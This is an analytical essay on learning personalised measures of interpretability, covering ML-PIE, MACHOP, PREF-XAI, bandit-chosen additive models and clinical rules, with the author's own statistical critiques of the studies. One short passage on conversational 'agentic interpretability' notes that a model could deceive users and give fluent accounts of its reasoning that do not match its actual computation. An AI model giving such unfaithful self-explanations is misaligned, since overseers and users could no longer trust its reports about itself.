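ML-PIE asks users to choose between formulas instead of rating each one from one to ten. Virgolin and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation, using the 2020 formula in place of a user. A network trained on choices learned the ranking faster than one trained on ratings, but the researchers gave the choice-trained network twice as many answers, reasoning that choosing takes less effort than rating.

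Research on other subjects also suggests that choices capture preferences better than ratings or written instructions. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, found that individual rankings correlated more closely with the group's when the experts chose between pairs (0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave ratings (0.71 to 0.87). One expert's ratings averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of ratings at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. If ML-PIE had used ratings, differences in how people use the scale could have looked like differences in what they find interpretable. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through choices than through written instructions. As few as two choices predicted what someone wanted as well as their instructions did.

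But a click doesn't record how strong the preference was, and users of ML-PIE can't answer that two formulas are equally clear. A user who sees x₁₀ − x₁₁ beside x₂ + x₀ still has to pick one. The user may also be torn, for example if one formula is easier to calculate and the other is easier to describe. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a formal model that allows for both indifference and conflict to examine why forced choices can seem to leave out part of what people value. ML-PIE has only one score per formula, so it treats an arbitrary click the same as a considered one.

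### Measuring the distance between two rankings

Once two users have trained their estimators, we can have both estimators rank the same formulas and see how far the rankings differ. Virgolin and colleagues used the Spearman footrule, which adds up how many places each formula moves between one ranking and the other:

footrule = (3 ÷ q) × sum of |position in ranking R − position in ranking S|

For r formulas, q is r² when r is even and r² − 1 when r is odd, so with four formulas q is 16. Suppose one user ranks the four formulas A, B, C, D.

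| Other user's ranking | Places moved by A, B, C, D | Sum | Footrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C, D | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.375 |
| D, C, B, A | 3, 1, 1, 3 | 8 | 1.5 |

A full reversal always gives 1.5, and a random order gives about 1 on average. Swapping two neighbours changes the value a lot in a list of four but hardly at all in a list of thousands.

### Sixty-one students

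Virgolin and colleagues tested ML-PIE with 61 engineering students in Italy and Sweden. The students completed 49 runs on data about house prices in Boston and 45 on data about credit applicants in Germany. They answered at least 100 questions in about half of the runs. The estimator's prediction before each click was rarely wrong.

The researchers then used each student's estimator to rank the roughly 9,000 different formulas found across all the runs. They also ranked the same formulas by size and by the 2020 formula. The last column of the table gives each footrule as the average number of places a formula moves between the two rankings. This average would be about 3,000 for two unrelated rankings.

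| Rankings compared | Average footrule | Average move |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.13 | 390 places |
| A student and the 2020 formula | 0.20 | 600 places |
| A student and size | 0.25 | 750 places |

Some pairs of students disagreed much more than average. The distribution of distances between students had a long tail for both data sets, and for housing a substantial share of the pairs was in it. Virgolin and colleagues conclude that some users disagree enough to need personal estimators.

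However, the averages support a new common measure more than they support personal ones. The students' rankings were closer to one another than to the rankings given by size or the 2020 formula, so a single estimator trained on everyone's answers would probably suit most students better than either existing measure. Only the tail of the distribution suggests that some students would need their own estimator.

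At the end of each run, the students saw formulas from their own run paired with about equally accurate ones from earlier searches that had used size or the 2020 formula. They chose the more interpretable formula in each pair without knowing which method had produced which. For the simpler formulas, halfway between the most accurate and the most interpretable in each run, the method made little difference. For more complex ones, the students preferred the ML-PIE formulas to those found with the 2020 formula by almost 15 percentage points for housing and 10 for credit. They also preferred the ML-PIE formulas to those found with size by 20 points for housing, but for credit they preferred those found with size by about 7 points.

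Virgolin and colleagues attribute the exception to the credit data, which simple sums and differences fit quite well. Even the most accurate credit formulas they list contain no logarithms or other non-arithmetic operations. If the formulas differ mainly in length, counting their parts is enough.

These margins are modest. If each of the 49 housing runs contributed one complex pair of each kind, a 15-point margin would mean about 28 choices to 21, and choosing at random would produce a gap at least that wide about 40% of the time. The other margins would not be clearly distinguishable from chance either.

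ML-PIE's formulas were also sometimes slightly less accurate. For the middling housing formulas, the average squared error on new data was 28.9 with ML-PIE, 25.0 with the 2020 formula and 24.2 with size. For the most accurate formulas, all three methods had errors of about 22.5. Virgolin and colleagues think the search did worse because the estimator's scores are noisy and keep changing as the user answers.

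### Differences between people or between runs?

A distance of 0.13 between two students' estimators doesn't show that the students differ by that much, because some features of ML-PIE make its users look more alike than they are and others make them look more different.

The warm-up starts every estimator from the same 2020 formula, so two students who answered hardly any questions would end up with similar estimators even if they disagreed completely. This may have lowered the average distance, but it can't explain all the similarity, since the students' rankings were closer to one another than to the formula they started from.

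Noise has the opposite effect. Each run evolves its own formulas and collects feedback on different pairs. Dropout also makes every score partly random, so the same estimator would rank the same formulas slightly differently each time. This matters most for formulas with the same six features, such as x₁₀ − x₁₁ and x₂ + x₀, because only noise determines their order.

Ties also complicate the comparison with size. No formula could have more than 25 components, so 9,000 formulas have at most 25 different sizes. If the formulas were spread evenly over these sizes, breaking the ties at random could by itself add about 0.04 to the footrule.

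People are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 74% where the original preference was strong and 59% where it was slight. Suppose that each person has a stable preference and their choice matches it 80% of the time. They would then agree with themselves in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, as observed. Two people with identical preferences would also agree in only 68% of cases, so their disagreement in the other 32% would not show that their preferences differ. Choices between formulas may be more consistent, but we would need to test that.

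The obvious check is to have some users do the same task twice. The average distance of 0.13 between students' estimators would be no evidence of personal differences if one student's two estimators were typically just as far apart. If they were typically 0.04 apart, most of the 0.13 would need another explanation. Virgolin and colleagues report no such repeat. However, if nobody did the same data set twice, 33 of the 61 students must have done both, since there were 94 runs. An estimator needs only the six features, so a student's housing estimator can also rank credit formulas. If its rankings were closer to those of the same student's credit estimator than to those of other students' credit estimators, that would be evidence of something stable about the person.

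Another check is to predict choices not used in training. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) learned a set of weights for each participant, which predicted an average of 75.8% of their answers to ten more random questions. To show that a measure is personal, a researcher would also need to try other people's weights on the same questions. If the nurse's own estimator predicts 76% of her choices and the engineer's predicts 75% of them, personalisation has barely improved the predictions.

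The blind test had a similar gap, because it did not compare ML-PIE with an estimator trained on all 61 students' answers.

In one respect, the experiment probably understates how much people differ. Virgolin and colleagues did not tell the students what the variables meant, because none of the students were experts in housing or credit, so a student couldn't know whether x₅ was the number of rooms or the crime rate. Familiar concepts are one of the main reasons to expect two readers to rank models in opposite orders, but neither the questions nor the six features took them into account. The students also had similar training. A nurse and an engineer who knew what every variable meant might produce rankings much further apart than 0.13. Virgolin and colleagues consider the lack of domain experts a major limitation, and expect the preference for personalised formulas to grow once estimators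 use features specific to a field.

### More detail from fewer answers

In *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024) gave ML-PIE more detailed descriptions of the formulas. They replaced the six features with general ones so that the system could also handle other kinds of model, such as decision trees.

They treated each formula as a tree with up to four levels and compared three ways to describe it. In (x₁ + x₂) × x₃, the multiplication sign is at the top, the plus sign and x₃ are on the next level, and x₁ and x₂ are below the plus sign. The housing data have 13 variables and the search could use seven operations, so the three descriptions have these numbers of inputs.

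| Description | What the network receives | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | How often each operation and variable appears, the number of constants and three numbers about the tree's shape | 24 |
| Counts by level | The same counts for each level separately, and the tree's shape | 87 |
| Exact positions | Which operation, variable or constant is at each of 15 positions | 315 |

All three record which variables a formula contains, so an estimator could learn that a particular user finds x₅ easier than x₇, which was impossible with the six features. But each extra input adds something the estimator must learn from the same few clicks.

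Nadizar and colleagues first tested the descriptions on simulated users, who answered by a fixed rule. Some always preferred the smaller formula, and some followed the 2020 formula. Others gave each operation and variable its own weight, and in the most complex version this weight also depended on the exact position of the operation or variable. Each estimator learned from up to 150 choices and then ranked 300 new formulas.

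Simple counts generally worked best, although the differences were not statistically significant. They could not fully capture users whose weights depended on position. The description with exact positions could do better for those users, but only after many answers.

In the simulations, ML-PIE's method of showing users the most uncertain formulas was generally no better than picking formulas at random, and became more effective on average only after 200 to 400 answers. The warm-up helped at the start, but networks without one caught up after 20 to 25 answers. This suggests that, if the students in the 2021 experiment answered 100 questions, the warm-up did little to make them look alike, though that warm-up was longer and the network was different.

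When Nadizar and colleagues ran the full search with simulated users, each user's idea of interpretability affected how accurate their formulas were. At the same point between the most accurate and the most interpretable formulas, accuracy on new data differed significantly between types of user in seven of ten comparisons. Whether users answered slowly at first and quickly later, or the other way round, made no significant difference. But a simulated user who answers every five seconds gives about 120 answers in a ten-minute run and never makes a careless click.

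Real users answered fewer questions. Nadizar and colleagues recruited 42 unpaid students of computer science and engineering in Trieste to use ML-PIE on the housing data and on data about buildings' heating needs. The system used simple counts, random questions and a warm-up on the 2020 formula. By the end of a run, participants had answered barely 50 questions on average, and the estimator still often failed to predict their next choice.

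In the blind test afterwards, each participant saw four pairs of formulas per data set and could also rate the two formulas in a pair as equally interpretable. Participants tended to prefer formulas from searches that used size or the 2020 formula, neither of which was designed for a particular person, over formulas from searches that used the personal measure.

Nadizar and colleagues blame the larger set of inputs and the small number of answers, since participants in the 2021 study had given about 100. (They say that the earlier network had four inputs, but the 2021 paper lists six.) Several other things had changed, including one of the data sets and how the system chose its questions, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. The researchers also report that participants who answered many questions preferred the ML-PIE formulas. But participants decided how many questions to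 answer, so those who answered more may have been more careful or better at reading formulas.

This failure shows the main risk of a personal measure, which is that it relies on little data and can be wrong because someone misclicked or stopped answering early. Size avoids these errors, although it is wrong about most people in some way. A personal measure is an improvement only if fitting the person removes more error than the lack of data adds. ML-PIE's measure, with barely 50 answers and 24 inputs, did not meet this condition.

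### Asking better questions

Fifty answers can be enough with a simpler scoring function and better questions. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) learned which explanations of Sudoku moves each of 30 people preferred. An explanation lists the filled cells and rules that force a number into a cell, and the same cell often has several possible explanations. In one of their examples, one explanation uses four filled cells and three rules, and another uses eight filled cells and one rule. They consider the second easier to understand, even though it is larger.

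Their measure is a weighted sum of such counts, with lower scores for better explanations. When a user chooses an explanation, the program adds to each weight a fraction of the difference between the rejected explanation's count and the chosen one's. Suppose that both weights start at 1, so the two explanations score 7 and 9, and the user picks the one with eight cells and one rule. The differences are 4 − 8 = −4 for cells and 3 − 1 = 2 for rules. With a fraction of 0.15, the weight for cells falls to 0.4 and the weight for rules rises to 1.3. The chosen explanation now scores 8 × 0.4 + 1.3 = 4.5 and the rejected one 4 × 0.4 + 3 × 1.3 = 5.5, so the order has changed to match the user's choice. (The real program also rescales the counts and uses more of them.)

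An older version of this method often showed users a pair of explanations in which one was worse in every respect, so the choice was obvious. In the new version, MACHOP, each explanation in a pair is better than the other in at least one way. MACHOP also favours pairs that differ in ways that seem important to the user or that earlier questions have rarely tested.

After 10, 30 and 50 choices, participants compared the learned explanations with the smallest possible ones on a new puzzle. The table shows how often they preferred each. In the remaining cases they had no preference.

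| Choices so far | MACHOP | Smallest | Older method | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 52% | 16% | 63% |
| 30 | 71% | 11% | 45% | 33% |
| 50 | 73% | 13% | 39% | 43% |

After 10 choices, the personal measure did worse than size, as it had for the students in Trieste. After 30, MACHOP did much better than size. The older method never did clearly better, even with the same people and the same number of choices, so which choices people are offered can matter as much as how many.

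This is better evidence for learned measures than either ML-PIE experiment, because the margins are large and the same people took part at every stage. But it doesn't show that the measures have to be personal. Most participants may have disliked explanations that combine several rules, so one set of learned weights could have worked for all of them. Foschini and colleagues compared the learned weights with size but not with another participant's weights. They also asked people which explanation they preferred, but didn't test which one helped them solve the puzzle.

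### Ranking a few rules

In *PREF-XAI*, Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026) ask the user for a single ranking instead of a series of choices. Ranking ten items settles 45 pairwise comparisons. Their method explains individual predictions of a neural network with if-then rules. Dozens of rules often fit the same case, so the user ranks a few and the program infers which others the user would like.

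It gives each rule a utility, which is a sum of separate parts:

utility = weights of the features the rule mentions + a × support + b × confirmation − c × length

Support is the share of all cases that satisfy both the rule's conditions and its prediction. Confirmation is how much more often the conditions hold in cases with that prediction than in other cases. Length is the number of conditions divided by the largest possible number. All the weights, including a, b and c, are zero or more and add up to 1.

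The program looks for weights that put the ranked rules in the user's order. Usually many sets of weights do this, so one version picks the set that makes the smallest gap between neighbouring rules as large as possible. Another version averages 10,000 random sets that fit the ranking. This version generally reproduced the full ranking slightly better.

In one example, a network had classified a breast tumour as benign, and a simulated user ranked 10 of the 15 rules that Greco and colleagues list. The program gave a weight of 0.227 to uniformity of cell size, 0.192 to normal nucleoli and 0 to bare nuclei (both features of the cell nuclei), and 0.180 to confirmation. One rule that the user had not ranked mentions all three cell features and has a confirmation of 0.798. Its utility is 0.227 + 0.192 + 0 + 0.180 × 0.798 = 0.563, the highest of all, and it was also the simulated user's true favourite.

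The inferred order of the 15 rules differs from the true one by three swaps of neighbours, a footrule of only 0.08. (Greco and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.41 for this example, but the two rankings they print imply about 0.94.)

The program ranked the rules nearly correctly even though some of its weights were badly wrong. The simulated user gave weight to support and hardly any to confirmation, while the program inferred the opposite. Rules with high support also tended to have high confirmation, so either could produce much the same order. The user's largest weight was on length, but the program set this to zero. We can therefore use such a measure to choose rules for someone without knowing why they like them, but it may fail on new rules if support and confirmation are not correlated among them.

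The utility will also usually be higher for a longer rule if it mentions features the user cares about, unless support or confirmation falls a lot. Mentioning another feature never reduces the first part of the sum. In this example, the added length of one more condition lowered the simulated user's utility by only about 0.017, while mentioning normal nucleoli raised it by 0.139. The form of the utility therefore assumes that people prefer such rules. Some may, but others may find them harder to follow.

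All the users in PREF-XAI were simulated, including those in the main experiments, which used data about bank customers, telephone customers and home-equity loans. For each user, the program drew weights at random and ranked the rules without mistakes, using the same formula that it later tried to recover. Under these conditions, the method recovered most of the users' favourite rules, and rankings of 7 to 12 rules seemed a reasonable compromise between accuracy and effort. Greco and colleagues leave studies with people to future work.

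Unlike simulated users, real users could have preferences that break the assumptions. For example, someone might value a rule that mentions cell size or one that mentions cell shape, but see no point in mentioning both because the two features are closely related. An additive utility can't represent that preference with any set of weights, because the second feature adds the same amount whether or not the first is there.

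## Do personalised models and explanations improve understanding?

ML-PIE and MACHOP learn what one person prefers, and in their user studies, people said which formula or explanation they liked better. To find out whether personalisation improves understanding, researchers have to give some people a personalised version and others a standard one, then test what each group can do with it. Such trials are rare, and most personalise the explanation rather than the model.

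### 92 models of the same bicycle rentals

Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, ran a trial with models that people can read directly. They used generalised additive models, which predict by adding up separate contributions. A model of demand at a bicycle-sharing company might look like this:

rentals = f₁(time) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(windspeed) + f₄(time, workday)

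Suppose 8 a.m. contributes 150 rentals, a temperature of 25°C contributes 40, a strong wind takes away 20, and the combination of 8 a.m. and a working day contributes another 60. The model predicts 230 rentals. The reader sees a curve for each feature and a heat map for each pair, and can look up every number in the sum.

Many such models predict the same data about equally well but look quite different. They form a Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rosenberger and colleagues produced their set by varying four things.

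| What varies | Options |
|---|---|
| Features left out | None, weekday, windspeed, both |
| Pairs of features with a heat map | 1, 2, 3 |
| Most steps allowed in a curve | 8, 16, 256 |
| Curves that can only rise or only fall | None, temperature, windspeed, both |

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 144 combinations, and 92 remained after the researchers removed overlapping ones. All 92 models accounted for at least 83% of the variation in rentals (an R² of at least 0.83). A user could therefore switch to a more readable model with little loss of accuracy, which wasn't always possible with ML-PIE's formulas.

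### How the program chose a model for each person

Rosenberger and colleagues matched models to people with a contextual bandit, a method that learns by trial and error which choice works best. *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations* (2021) describes a bandit as a program that observes a situation, makes a choice and receives a reward. The program has to balance repeating choices that have done well (exploitation) against trying choices it knows little about (exploration). If it explores too little, it may never find the best model, but exploring too much wastes the user's time on unhelpful ones.

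In this trial, the program chose which model to show next. The user rated how helpful the model was for drawing conclusions, from 1 to 7, and the program converted high ratings to a reward of +1 and low ones to −1. It used these rewards to estimate a weight for each of the 14 options in the table, separately for each user.

The program explored using Thompson sampling. It represented its uncertainty about each weight with a normal distribution, initially with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Before each choice, it drew one random value from each distribution and showed the model that would be best if those values were correct.

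Suppose that, after a few ratings, the weight for one heat map has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The weight for three heat maps still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7, because the user has hardly seen any models with three. One heat map looks better on average, but the random value for three will be higher about a third of the time, and the user will then see a model with three. Each rating narrows the distributions of the options it concerns, so the program gradually settles on those the user seems to like.

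In *Exploring XAI Users' Needs*, Schröppel and Förster (2024) had earlier used the same approach to adjust post-hoc explanations of an image classifier. They reported that the personalised explanations were more effective than ones designed to suit everyone.

### 44 settings for 53 people

Rosenberger and colleagues recruited 108 people with at least two years of management experience. After a tutorial, the participants rated a series of models. The program then gave 53 participants a model based on their ratings and the other 55 a randomly chosen one.

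The 53 people ended up with 44 different settings. Rosenberger and colleagues take this as evidence against a single model for everyone, but a program that had learned nothing would have produced nearly as much variety (author's own arithmetic). A random draw from 92 settings misses any particular one with probability 91/92, so 53 draws all miss it with probability (91/92)⁵³, or about 0.56. That leaves 44% of the settings drawn at least once:

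92 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 40

Chance would usually give between 36 and 45 different settings, so the observed 44 can't show that people had distinct needs.

The consistency of each user's rewards is stronger evidence. For every user and option, the researchers calculated the information gain, which is 1 if all the rewards were the same and 0 if they were evenly split between +1 and −1. Three positive rewards out of four give about 0.19. The average information gain was above zero for the options, and Rosenberger and colleagues conclude that people could tell the models apart in ways that mattered to them.

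But this measure is also above zero for someone who answers at random. If a user decided each answer by coin toss, the average information gain would be about 0.22 with four answers per option and 0.5 with two. A user who finds every model helpful would score the maximum of 1 on every option without preferring any of them.

The comparison between users is more convincing. Nearly everyone disliked models in which only the windspeed curve had to keep rising or falling. When the same constraint applied to both windspeed and temperature, some people consistently approved and others consistently objected. Part of this disagreement could be because some people rate more generously than others, since everyone had the same cut-off between +1 and −1. As with ML-PIE, it would help to know whether people's own weights predict their ratings better than someone else's do.

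### Personal models and the quality of conclusions

In the last part of the trial, each participant wrote five conclusions that a manager could draw from their assigned model. The researchers scored each conclusion from 0 to 2 on how specific it was, how well it used the business context and how complex it was, for a maximum of 6. The average was 1.82 with personalised models and 1.88 with random ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.659). Participants' perceptions did not differ significantly either, with average usefulness ratings, for example, of 5.98 and 5.97.

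The trial was large enough that its results make a big benefit unlikely. If we treat every conclusion as independent, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.27 points to a gain of about 0.15 (author's arithmetic). The true range is somewhat wider because each person drew five conclusions, and conclusions from the same person tend to resemble each other.

However, the scores are a poor measure of understanding. None of the three criteria covers whether a conclusion is true of the model, and Rosenberger and colleagues note that most conclusions only described the plots, such as that rentals were busiest on Friday and Saturday. Statements about how several features combine also score higher for complexity. Someone who chose a model with a single heat map because it was easier to read would have had less material for such statements than someone randomly assigned a model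 with three. Questions with right answers, such as how many rentals the model predicts for a windy Tuesday morning, would have avoided both problems.

The models may also have been too easy for the study to show much. They had at most five features and participants had a tutorial beforehand, so perhaps any of the 92 would have been good enough. In that case, people can have real and stable preferences that don't affect what they learn.

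### Hints for students who skip explanations

Two other trials did test performance, and both found large benefits. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Vedant Bahel, Harshinee Sriram and Cristina Conati used the same tutoring program in which less conscientious students had seemed to learn more with explanations. They recruited only students who scored low on both conscientiousness and need for cognition, reasoning that these students would benefit from explanations but tend not to open them.

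The 16 students in the control group had to click a button to see why they had received a hint. For the other 23, the first page of the explanation opened by itself, and a message encouraged them to keep reading if they tried to close it within 27 seconds. The explanations had the same text in both groups. Three of the 23 received no hints, so the researchers left them out.

Only seven control students opened an explanation. The control group spent an average of 6.6 seconds per hint looking at explanations, compared with 34.1 seconds for the students whose explanations opened automatically. On a test of the algorithm, the control group gained 20% of the marks still available to them, while the other group gained 70% (p < 0.001).

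The trial is good evidence that the new display helped these students, but weak evidence for personalisation. Everyone in it had the same two traits, so it could not show whether students with other traits would have gained less or done worse. Three control students said they hadn't noticed the button, a problem that a better display would solve for anyone. To test personalisation, Bahel and colleagues would need to give both displays to conscientious students as well.

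The study should also be repeated because the effect was so large. At 2.88 standard deviations, it would put the average student in one group above more than 99% of the other. The two control students who spent longest on the later pages of the explanations learned very little, so more reading doesn't reliably lead to more learning. The test covered the algorithm that the program teaches. Students only rated how well they understood the program's choice of hints, and those ratings were higher with the new display.

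### The same sentences in a different order

Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, compared a person's own measure with someone else's, which the other trials did not do. They changed only the order of the sentences in an explanation.

First, 122 people read about four everyday offers, such as a mobile-phone plan and a meal-kit delivery, and wrote what they thought of each. Every offer included six kinds of information, such as its price, how to get there and when it was available. A program estimated how prominent each kind was in a person's writing and which kinds the person mentioned together.

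The participants then read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert, each explained in six sentences. The program ordered the sentences by how prominent each kind of information was in the person's earlier writing, then moved together the two kinds that the person had linked most often. If someone usually wrote about price first and often mentioned travel in the same sentence, the sentence about travel would move up to second place.

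Each person saw one recommendation in each of four orders. After they finished reading, the explanation disappeared and they answered two multiple-choice questions about it.

| Basis of the order | Correct answers | Felt they understood |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's own writing | 86.5% | 63.1% |
| Another participant's writing | 66.0% | 32.8% |
| The average of all other participants | 63.9% | 34.4% |
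| A language model given the reader's profile | 73.0% | 44.3% |

The reader's own order had a significant advantage over each of the others (p < 0.001). Each person's profile served as the "other participant" exactly once, so the first two rows of the table used the same set of orders and differed only in whether the order matched the reader. An order that was clearer for everyone would have raised the scores in both rows equally. The 20-point gap therefore reflects an interaction between reader and explanation, of the kind that studies of personality traits have struggled to find.

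The study is still far from showing that people understand personalised models better. People answered questions from memory about the facts of an event, such as a condition for using a ticket, and didn't have to work out how a recommender or any other model reaches its outputs. The effect is also surprisingly large for six short sentences that people could read at their own pace, and the study doesn't identify a mechanism. It used eight questions in all and recruited participants from lecture halls and social media. For the concert, the language model's order did slightly better than the reader's own (78.3% against 73.4%).

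A similar experiment with readable models would be fairly easy, because the terms of a formula or the curves of an additive model can appear in any order without changing the predictions. Researchers could order them by the reader's own profile or by another person's, leave them on the screen, and ask the reader to predict the model's outputs.

### Explanations written for a reader

A language model can rewrite an explanation for each reader, so it could in principle adapt the vocabulary, level of detail and order. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4 adapted explanations to readers' educational levels. They compiled 13,392 questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and instructed the model to answer each one for someone with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education.

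People who didn't know the intended level then read a sample of the answers and judged who each would suit. They picked the intended level about half the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing. The figure was 79% for answers that the researchers had found on websites for 40 of the questions.

The answers for higher levels were longer and used rarer words, but weren't much harder to read. On a standard scale of reading ease, where higher is easier, GPT-4's answers averaged 54 for elementary school, 46 for high school and 35 for graduates. Within each level, the standard deviation was more than 14 points, so many "graduate" answers were easier to read than many "elementary" ones.

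In a second study, people at each level of education said whether an answer told them something new and whether they could connect it to what they already knew. By this measure, the answers from websites were 20% more informative than GPT-4's. GPT-4's answers matched the needs of physics graduates least well, and were both informative and at the right level for them on only 19% of the questions.

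These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4 given a single short instruction, so current models may well do better. The label "graduate" is a more lasting problem because it doesn't specify the reader's subject. A psychology graduate may know no more about the scattering of light than someone who left education after high school. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) found similar confusion with job profiles. When a language model wrote explanations of construction plans for different kinds of user, readers identified the intended kind in 49.8% of their responses.

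Neither result measures understanding directly. Whether readers can tell whom an explanation is for, or find it at the right level for them, does not show whether they learned from it.

### Models that explain themselves in conversation

A system can learn more about a user from a conversation than from a label. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should help users understand them over many turns, while learning what each user knows and finds confusing. A user who says they have never studied statistics shouldn't have to repeat it, and the model could offer a clarification or a short quiz without being asked. The paper contrasts this approach with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internal parts.

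They also propose a test that extends simulatability to conversations. Suppose someone wants to know which requests a language model refuses. After discussing this with the model, the person predicts whether it would refuse each of a set of new requests, and the researcher compares the predictions with what the model does. The paper argues for a research programme and doesn't report a trial, so there is no evidence yet that people predict better after a conversation than after reading a standard explanation.

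Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model's cooperation, which makes it a poor choice for detecting deception, and that a conversation may leave out important behaviour. They also acknowledge that models have little insight into why they behave as they do. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent account of a model's reasoning need not match the computation behind its output, and that results are hard to reproduce because each conversation is different. Two nurses who talk to the same system could get different accounts of it, and someone would have to check whether both were true.

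This is less of a problem when the conversation is about a separate, readable model. If a language model's explanation includes the claim that strong wind reduces bicycle rentals, a manager can check it against the windspeed curve. Everyone sees the same curve, even when the conversation is adapted to each person.

### Confidence, ratings and test answers

The main objection to personalisation is that giving people explanations they like may make them more confident without improving their understanding. Suppose a user finds explanation A helpful 80% of the time and explanation B 60% of the time, but correctly predicts 60% of the model's outputs with A and 75% with B. A bandit algorithm that learns from the user's ratings will choose A more reliably the longer it runs.

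Explanations can satisfy people, or make them feel that they understand a model, without helping them make better decisions or predict what the model will do. Munduku and Negre cite experiments by Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff on recommender systems, in which personalised explanations increased people's satisfaction but made their decisions less effective. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after reading explanations, then predicted its decisions poorly. Language models could make people overestimate their understanding even more because they write fluently. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's text to charts that explained predictions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. It also raised trust by 0.26 points, apparently because people felt that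 they understood more, so the extra trust is unwarranted if they did not.

The objection doesn't apply to every kind of personalisation. Munduku and Negre tested a program that had learned from what people wrote rather than from what they said they liked. People felt they understood more and also answered more questions correctly, and they were no more likely to accept the recommendation.

A bandit can also learn from the results of people's decisions. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a system that learns which kind of help leads each person to better decisions, starting with no information about them. The options included a consensus of experts and a language model's prediction. A personal policy beat a single policy for the whole population for some patterns of expertise but not others. Better decisions don't necessarily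 show understanding, because someone can get the right answer by copying the experts. To personalise for interpretability, the reward would have to depend on whether the person correctly answers a question about the model.

It takes many test questions to learn which explanation or model works best for one person, though. Suppose someone gets 70% of questions right on average with one explanation and 60% with another. After 20 questions on each, the better explanation would be ahead only about 70% of the time. Raising this to 95% would take roughly 130 questions on each (author's own arithmetic), and comparing 92 models would take more. People also learn as they go, so seeing the first explanation may improve their score with the second.

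The choice of questions used to test understanding also matters. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a bandit algorithm rewarded when people correctly predicted the model's output would have shown them the small model's coefficients, even though seeing these made it harder for people to correct the model's large mistake.

With enough users, researchers can test whether personalisation is worth the effort. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) used data from a large online tutoring system to choose which help students receive, with learning as the reward. It compared policies that pick what works best for students overall with policies that also consider each student's ability and response time. The results suggest that the common policies may do about as well as the personal ones.

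## What does interpretability require in healthcare?

Learning a separate measure of interpretability for every person takes many answers, and its benefits are uncertain. One measure per field would be a compromise that takes fewer answers, and it would fit Rudin's view that interpretability is domain-specific. Medicine is a good place to test the idea because clinicians share years of training and a technical vocabulary, and hundreds of them have taken part in experiments.

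*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* reproduces a definition of comprehensibility for a group, by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues (2018). The comprehensibility of a program P for a population S is the average accuracy with which people from S can apply P to new cases after studying it briefly and putting it away. Suppose S is the nurses on a ward. If half of them classify 90% of new patients correctly with some model and the other half classify 50% correctly, the model's comprehensibility for S is 70%, which describes none of them. A measure for a whole field is therefore useful only if people in the field are much alike, or at least rank models in the same order.

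### Medical terms

In the same survey, Boris Kovalerchuk and colleagues call a model explainable if experts in a field understand it and know how to apply it to new cases. They call it explained only if the experts also accept it because it is accurate and fits what they know from outside the data. If the explanation relies on terms foreign to the field, such as distances or hidden layers, they call the model "quasi-explainable".

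By this standard, even a short clinical formula can fall short. Take the one that scored patients by age and diastolic blood pressure:

risk = 0.1 × (age − 40) + 0.05 × (pressure − 80)

Kovalerchuk and colleagues object that a weighted sum of quantities as different as blood pressure and temperature has no medical meaning, because doctors never add them. They also warn against reading the weights as importance. Here, the weight for age is twice the weight for pressure. If the clinic recorded age in decades instead of years, the weight for age would be 20 times the weight for pressure, but every prediction would stay the same.

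They propose replacing the formula with rules. Suppose the clinic treats anyone who scores above 2.5. That means a pressure above 90 at age 60, and above 110 at age 50. A rule such as "from 60 to 69, treat if the pressure is above 90" contains only terms that clinicians use, but it is only an approximation. A patient of 69 with a pressure of 85 scores 2.9 + 0.25 = 3.15, yet the rule would leave this patient untreated. Narrower age bands would reduce such errors but add more rules. The rules are in better medical language but are longer than the formula, so a measure of interpretability based on size would rank the formula higher.

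The objection to sums seems too strong. The first weight converts years into points of risk and the second converts pressure into the same points, so the formula adds quantities in the same unit. Hospitals already use early warning scores, which typically add up points for different vital signs. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) notes that people don't regard such rule-based tools as opaque. Clinicians may have got used to them, in which case the vocabulary of a field can grow to include a new kind of model.

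Doctors may also use the same word to mean different things. In an example from Kovalerchuk and colleagues, a doctor is sure that high blood pressure matters for heart problems but much less sure where "high" begins. Two doctors could both accept a rule about high blood pressure but disagree about whether "high" should start at 90 or 100.

### Why asthma appeared to lower the risk

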